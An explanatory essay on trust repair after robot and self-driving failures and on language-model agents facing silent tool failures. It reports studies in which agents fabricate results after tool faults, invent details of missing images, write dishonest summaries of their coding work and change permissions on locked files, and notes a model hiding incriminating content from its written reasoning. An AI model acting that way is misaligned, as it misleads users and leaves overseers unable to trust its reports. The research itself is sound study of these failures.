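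*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) put 480 people through an online simulation of an office emergency. The robot first led them to a meeting room, either directly or by way of a figure of eight. The emergency then began with a 40-second countdown. The table shows how many people followed a robot that led them towards an exit.

| | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
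|---|---|---|
| Nobody else in sight | 75% | 60% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |

With about 60 people in each condition, the drop from 75% to 60% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08), but the drop from 45% to 12% is much too large for that. An earlier mistake may therefore matter most when people have an alternative to the robot. In the physical experiment, each volunteer faced the smoke with no crowd to follow.

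Experiments with physical robots have been less conclusive. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports "mixed results" from physical experiments meant to confirm or refute the simulations. In a later physical experiment, described in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), 12 of 14 people followed a robot towards a distant, unfamiliar exit. That robot had made no earlier mistake, so the experiment doesn't show whether a failure would have stopped people from following it. Wagner and colleagues designed a virtual-reality version in which the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a fire or a shooting. They expected people to follow it anyway, but their paper describes only the design.

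According to The Christian Science Monitor, Robinette and his co-authors concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or make it clear when they are malfunctioning. The timing of that signal seems to matter. Some volunteers followed the robot after hearing that it had broken down, and people questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. A warning light on the robot in the smoky hallway might therefore make people more wary of following it than an announcement ten minutes earlier would.

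### Apologies, denials, promises and explanations

Researchers use the term trust repair for anything a system does to win back trust after a failure. They have mostly tested four kinds of message. ScienceBlog describes an experiment in which 164 people checked the work of a robot that loaded boxes onto a conveyor belt in a virtual warehouse. After loading a wrong box, the robot apologised, denied the mistake and blamed something else, explained that the serial number was wrong, or promised to do better.

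In a separate experiment, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan studied repeated mistakes. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports that after three mistakes, none of the four kinds of message fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. However, *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that trust may not have had time to recover between mistakes.

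Esterwood and Robert later ran a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Every study included a condition in which the robot did not try to repair trust. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that trying to repair trust had a statistically significant but very small effect, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood considers the effect too small to be useful in practice and thinks the field needs a new approach.

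A small average effect can hide larger effects in some groups. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed 64 civilians and 65 soldiers videos of a house search in which a drone flew ahead and reported whether each floor was safe. The drone reported that the second floor was safe, but the viewer then encountered a thief or a smoking bomb there. For half the participants, the drone then attributed the error to a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and apologized for putting them in danger, while for the other half it said nothing.

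Among civilians, average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 on a six-point scale. It then rose by 0.80 with the apology and by 0.34 without it, a significant difference. Among soldiers, the apology had no significant effect. In a debriefing, some soldiers said that people in the military admit to a misjudgement but seldom say sorry.

The participants gave their final rating before they knew whether the drone's next report was correct, so they had no new evidence about its accuracy. The apology arguably gave them a reason to doubt the drone more, because a camera that has just given a faulty signal may do so again. Trust still rose, even when the drone was silent. Kox and colleagues suggest that a short period without another danger was enough to reassure people.

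Civilians also kept more trust in the drone when it gave a confidence level beforehand. After a wrong all-clear given "with 70% certainty", their trust was 0.43 points higher than after the same all-clear given with no sign of doubt. This effect seems more justified than that of the apology, because people can use the information that there is a 30% chance of error.

Findings from other studies conflict on whether a robot should blame itself for a failure. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot deviated from a person's directions. Blaming external factors repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity worked worst. But *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites two studies in which apologies that accepted the blame worked better than those that placed it elsewhere. The tasks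 and failures differed, and Bai and Chen tested explanations rather than apologies. People may resent an apology that blames an outside cause, even if they would accept that cause as information.

*WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that denying a failure can be worse than saying nothing, and in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. Promises can also backfire, because trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails again after a simpler repair. A car that swerves should therefore promise it won't happen again only if it is likely to keep that promise.

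Trust also recovers more fully when a failure is explained as a mistake than as a deliberate choice. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robotic partner led participants into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the failure as an error repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness, while explaining it as a choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability, and people continued to doubt its goodwill and integrity. This gives companies a motive to present design decisions as detection errors. For example, Waymo's car detected possible flood water and drove on, but people would have forgiven this more readily if the company had falsely said that the car failed to recognise the flood.

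*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. According to that theory, people with the time and motivation to think weigh the content of a message, while others respond more to cues such as its tone. If trust repair works this way, a driver in a hurry might respond to an apology, while an engineer might respond only to an explanation of the fault.

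### Explanations that help people find the fault

Besides helping to win back trust, an explanation can tell people what to fix. For example, if a delivery robot stops because a wet leaf is covering part of its lidar, an explanation could tell its owner to remove the leaf.

| Message | What the owner can do | What the owner can expect next |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry for the delay" | Restart the robot and hope | No idea |
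| "Sensor fault" | Check every sensor | More trouble, of an unknown kind |
| "Lidar blocked, front left" | Wipe the window | Normal service once it is clean |
| The same, then "view clear" after wiping | Confirm that the repair worked | Normal service |

The last two messages change what the robot can do as well as how the owner feels about it. Their value is limited by the accuracy of the diagnosis. If the monitor attributes the failure to the lidar when the real fault is a loose cable, the owner will wipe a clean window and learn nothing, or will trust the robot again for the wrong reason.

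Much of the research on trust repair measures only how people rate the robot. Kox and colleagues, for example, did not ask participants which dangers a drone with a faulty infrared camera was likely to miss next. An experiment on diagnosis would have to give people a robot with a hidden fault, vary the message, and count how many people found and fixed the fault.

The experiment by Matsuo and colleagues, in which drivers heard an explanation after each take-over, comes closest to this. They could not repair the car, but the explanation linked the cause of the problem to a condition they could see, so they could recognise the problem when it came back without an alert.

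Giving people evidence they can check also seems to help. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested apologies after scripted failures. Afterwards, people's ratings of the robot's communication recovered strongly, but their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. For information-giving tasks, the study recommends that a robot show a photograph of the workspace and a confidence score, and let people verify the result. A photograph of a leaf on the lidar would let the owner confirm the diagnosis before acting.

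Time limits how much a system can explain. Nayyar et al. (2020) note that an explanation might persuade people to follow an evacuation robot but could also slow them down. Emergency workers avoid conversation for that reason. The explanation in *When Robots Say No* comes during the violation, to improve the chances of restoring trust. That timing suits a robot refusing an instruction in a calm setting better than one leading an evacuation.

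Different people also need different explanations of the same failure. Omeiza and colleagues divide them into end users (such as passengers and pedestrians), engineers, and regulators and insurers. They illustrate the needs of investigators with the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing a road and nobody sees it. Investigators would want to know what the car had observed and which road rules and signs it had acted on.

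### Restoring the right amount of trust

Most trust-repair studies count a rise in trust as a success, but whether it is an improvement depends on how reliable the machine now is. Suppose a robot was 95% reliable until a sensor failed, and is 70% reliable until somebody replaces it. After seeing the failure, its user thinks it is 65% reliable. An apology raises that estimate to 85%, which is less accurate.

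| User's belief | Sensor replaced (95% reliable) | Sensor still faulty (70% reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, after the failure | 30 points too low | 5 points too low |
| 85%, after the apology | 10 points too low | 15 points too high |

The same apology can make a user's trust in a robot more or less accurate, depending on the robot's condition. A study that measures trust without specifying that condition can't show which effect the apology had.

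This is the basis of an ethical objection to trust repair. An apology takes the company almost no effort, while the user carries the risk of relying on a machine that is no better than before. Apologies work partly because people respond to machines as they would to other people, although a robot's expression of regret is no evidence of whether it will fail again. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that trust based on such human-like cues may be misplaced and compromise safety, and say that maximising trust should not be a goal in itself. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, people who were generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies, and they may be the people who most need a reason to be cautious.

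According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Ayanna Howard, one of the researchers behind the emergency robot experiment, said that designers should also build robots to reduce people's trust when that trust could harm them. Wagner argues that evacuation robots should look and act like authority figures, because people often ignore alarms. But a robot that people obey more readily also does more damage when it is wrong. Wagner gives higher priority to showing that such a robot will do no harm before anyone deploys it.

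Kox and colleagues cite research in which people expected machines to be nearly infallible and lost more trust after a machine's error than after a human's. Someone who abandons a good system after one rare failure may end up less safe, so an apology that keeps them using it long enough to see it work could help them. This defence of apologies holds only if the system really is good, which the person hearing the apology usually can't check.

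A message meant to restore trust is easier to justify when it reports a change in the machine. People have a reason to trust the machine more if they are told "we replaced the sensor", but "the sensor is still faulty, so keep your hands on the wheel" is a reason not to. When Waymo filed its recall over flooded roads in May 2026, it had not yet released a software fix, so an honest apology to passengers would have had to mention that its cars might still slow down for a flood and then drive into it.

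## Do these findings hold for AI agents built on language models?

A language model is a neural network that produces text. An agent built on one can also call tools, for example to read files, query databases or run programs. A user might ask for last quarter's revenue and receive a figure without seeing the spreadsheet behind it. The difference between announced and silent failures matters at least as much for these agents as for cars. It is less clear whether the findings about people's trust apply to agents, because the main experiments on failed tools involved no users.

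### What takes the place of a failed sensor

An agent depends on its tools and the documents people give it, and these can fail in much the same ways as sensors.

| Sensor failure | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Dropout | A database returns an error, or an image fails to upload |
| Blockage | A long document stops halfway |
| Stuck value | A saved copy of a web page still shows last month's price |
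| False value | A search ignores one of its conditions and returns a count that is too high |

A user's request can also be out of distribution while every tool works.

False values can come from very small mistakes. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) sent four similar searches to a commercial service, with filters for job seniority and company size. Searching for "vp" returned 28,417 results, but "vice_president" returned none. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884 results, the same as leaving the range out. The service reported success every time. An agent that searched for "vice_president" could easily conclude that no such people existed.

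### Reporting a gap and filling it

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses a request for a bank balance to illustrate the choice an agent faces when a tool fails. The tool reports success but returns "#Zx!!" where the balance should be. An honest agent says the account service returned an unreadable value. Another gives a made-up balance of $4,182.30. An agent can also mislead the user by claiming it can't access balances, even though it has a tool for doing so.

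Made-up results can be harder to recognise when part of the data is real. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that had to total the revenue in a table. The tool returned only half the rows and no error. The agent added those rows correctly but reported the sum, 32,000, as "total revenue across all rows". The true figure was 48,750, and nothing in the answer would make a reader suspicious.

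Agents did better when the operating system refused them access to a file, which left them with nothing to add up. In 78% of these runs, the agent said that the data were unavailable or gave no result. In 15%, it still gave a false answer.

### How often agents notice

Four experiments from autumn 2026, including the two above, deliberately broke agents' tools. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) gave agents 36 counting tasks, each with six kinds of silent fault. Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 requests and based their main results on 688 of them. Kaynar and colleagues used 30 tasks in 2,100 runs with faults.

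| Experiment | Models | Announced failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning | Noticed in 91% of trials | Noticed in 59% |
| Sethi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Misled the user in 0% | Misled the user in 3% to 45%, depending on the fault |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | False answer in 15% (access refused) | False answer in 38% (partial data) |
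| Dip and colleagues | Seven open models; GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Not tested | Wrong count in 74% (open models) and 59% to 89% (GPT-5.6) |

The rates measure different things, so those in the same column can't be compared with each other. But all three experiments that tested both kinds of failure found that agents handled silent failures much worse. Kraishan's 59% slightly overstates how well the agents did, because they also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the tool had worked correctly.

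Cut-off data caused the most false answers in Kaynar and colleagues' tests but the fewest of any silent fault in Sethi and colleagues' tests. This is probably because different things were cut. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, the requested value itself was missing, which is easy to notice, whereas an agent can still calculate a total from half a table.

In a study by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times gave false answers in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried at most once. The researchers had expected that agents might instead invent answers after struggling with a broken tool. Most false answers came from agents that accepted bad data the first time they saw it. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, false answers rose from 17% to 26% of all runs.

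More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, however. In Kraishan's experiment, models with extended reasoning detected failures about 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed course more often but did not recover more often.

Models have invented details at some of the highest rates when images were missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images without supplying any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis that wasn't based on any image.

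*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation. Training data never contain questions with the image missing, so models never learn to point out that it is missing. Many questions can also be answered from their wording alone, so a model can do well in training while ignoring the image.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* describes a related test that Anthropic runs on its Claude models, with 500 prompts that require unavailable tools and 500 that refer to missing material such as attachments. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 invented nothing in about 90% of the first set and 92% of the second. These results are far better than those for missing images, but the prompts were different, so it isn't clear how much the models have improved.

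### Are these models still representative?

The exact rates probably don't describe the best current models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 are old, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope. None of the four experiments tested GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

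Some evidence suggests the pattern will persist. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three OpenAI models that Dip and colleagues tested, gave the most wrong counts. DeepSeek-V4 gave the fewest false answers in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, but it still gave them in 27% of its runs with partial data. Newer models can also be worse than older ones at noticing missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations and was weaker when information might be missing. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on a test of factual recall but 15th on how often models decline or admit ignorance instead of answering wrongly.

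### Warning the agent

Designers can warn an agent as well as its user. Instructions to be careful have had mixed results. Kraishan told two models to check briefly whether each result was as expected, but they detected no more failures than without the instruction. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and misleading answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

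The second instruction may have worked better because a model could detect most of the failures if it checked for them. A balance of "#Zx!!" is plainly unusable, but Kraishan's false values looked normal. Kaynar and colleagues' results support this explanation. Telling agents never to invent data cut false answers from 15% to 6% when the system refused access, but did not reduce them when the data was partial.

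An agent needs outside evidence to tell whether a plausible value is wrong, much as a car needs a second sensor to check a clear picture of an empty road. Dip and colleagues got this evidence by asking the same database related questions. Suppose a catalogue holds 160 blood samples, of which 50 are frozen. The agent asks for frozen blood samples, but the database ignores the word "frozen" and returns 160. A checking program then asks for blood samples that are *not* frozen, and again gets 160. The two results should add up to 160, but they add up to 320, so something is wrong.

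Giving agents this evidence as a warning hardly helped, lowering the open models' wrong counts from 74% to 70%. When the experimenters also told the agents that they could answer "cannot be determined", wrong counts fell to 18%, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. It fell to 1.7% when the software running the tools withheld the suspect number and accepted only counts that had passed the check.

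That safeguard mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. In 96% of runs with a fault, the agents said they couldn't determine the count, and correct answers fell from 16% to 2%. The safeguard also depends on having the right check. On six new kinds of fault the researchers wrote afterwards, 24.5% of answers were still wrong.

Dip and colleagues also told the GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves. Sol's wrong counts fell from 89% to 2.5%, but its accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 99% to 29%. An agent told to check for faults can therefore become as useless as an oversensitive alarm. When the software ran the check and withheld suspect counts, Sol gave no wrong counts and answered every fault-free task correctly.

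### Does "I'm not sure" help people?

An agent that suspects a problem can express doubt in words, which serves the same purpose as an uncertainty display in a car. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they followed fewer, though still some, wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

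So expressing doubt can reduce users' reliance on an agent's wrong answers more than on its right ones, but this depends on which answers the agent hedges. Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its user looks up every question where it hedges and gets 80% of those right.

| What the agent hedges | Correct in the end |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| 30 answers at random | About 73 |
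| 20 of the 30 wrong answers and 10 of the 70 right ones | 84 |

Random hedging takes users as much effort as accurate hedging and helps them very little. It may also teach them to skip over hedging words, much as false alarms teach people to ignore alarms.

In a silent failure, the model often has no grounds for doubt, so honest wording alone can't solve the problem. Dip and colleagues' agents stated an average confidence of 1.00 when the tools worked and 0.43 after the checking program issued a warning, so their wording did reflect the evidence once they had it. But only 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so many users would have received a number without learning that it had failed a check.

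Surveys can't establish whether users' reliance is appropriate. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. People who felt that their trust matched their system's performance relied on it more. But the survey didn't measure that performance, so someone who confidently trusts invented answers would look well calibrated.

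### A chatbot whose reliability changes

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tracked people's trust while a chatbot got better or worse. Fifteen people used it, five each for hiring, financial and legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer sometimes instructed the chatbot to produce a flawed answer or to correct one.

The software compared two estimates, each between 0 and 1. The machine's trustworthiness, *M*, was the weight of evidence that it was trustworthy plus half of the undecided weight. These weights started at 0.85 and 0.15, so *M* started at 0.925. The observer then recorded good and bad events, which raised or lowered *M*. The human estimate, *H*, was based on whether people accepted each answer and how they rated it, with acceptance making up about 85% of the weight.

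The trust gap is *H* − *M*. A gap above a set threshold counts as overtrust, and a gap below the negative of that threshold counts as undertrust. The thresholds ranged from 0.06 for legal tasks to 0.08 for hiring.

In one legal session, a flaw lowered *M* to 0.492 while *H* stood at 0.876, a gap of 0.384. After the participant saw and rated the answer, *H* fell to 0.650 and the gap shrank to 0.158. Such a drop in *H* was the exception. In 16 of the 25 cases where *M* dropped, *H* did not change, even at the next step. Experts in the subject reacted no more reliably than other participants.

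The interface showed people both estimates, so this resembles the drone experiment in which a falling reliability indicator had no significant effect on behaviour. A standard message asking people to verify the output also had little effect, leaving *H* unchanged on 21 of the 26 occasions when it appeared alone during overtrust.

These results are better evidence of how the testbed behaves than of how people do. The sample is very small, and *M* records the observer's opinion of each event, not the measured quality of the answers. If a flaw was trivial, unchanged trust may have been reasonable. The starting value of *M* came from the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, which is little evidence of how well it handles employment law. That value also put everyone in "undertrust" before they had asked a question, since *H* started at 0.658 on average. If *M* had started at 0.70,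 the average participant would have counted as well calibrated.

### What differs from vehicles

A driver can see through the windscreen that the car is drifting out of its lane, but the user of an agent often can't see the file it read. An answer based on half the data is as fluent as one based on all of it. People overseeing agents may therefore need a way to check what the agent read, such as a count of rows read beside the total, more than a general statement of confidence. The experiments above didn't test whether such evidence helps users catch silent failures.

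The range of possible failures is also much wider for agents. A carmaker can test its cameras in fog and glare and restrict the car to certain roads, but an agent may use services its designers have never seen, and those services change. Dip and colleagues probed 15 public research databases and found that 11 had at least one silent fault, with one count inflated 691 times. Designers would struggle to give users a success rate for conditions this varied, so calibrated trust is a less well-defined goal.

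Agents have an advantage over automated cars because many of their tasks can wait while software repeats a query or a person checks a result, whereas a driver may have only seconds to take over on a motorway. But no single fallback suits every task. In Dip and colleagues' tests, repeating each call worked well for faults that cleared quickly, but it also repeated bookings, payments or messages more than twice per run. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on files they couldn't open, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 10% to 82%, but in a real office somebody may have locked those files on purpose.

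Finally, the agent often writes the account of its own failure. Air France 447's recorders captured data regardless of what the crew understood, but a user may have only the agent's summary. These summaries appear to be getting more honest. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Even an honest agent can't report a failure it hasn't noticed, and its written reasoning may not reveal the failure either. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A log kept by the software that runs the tools is a better basis for an incident report, because it records what each tool returned whether or not the agent understood it.
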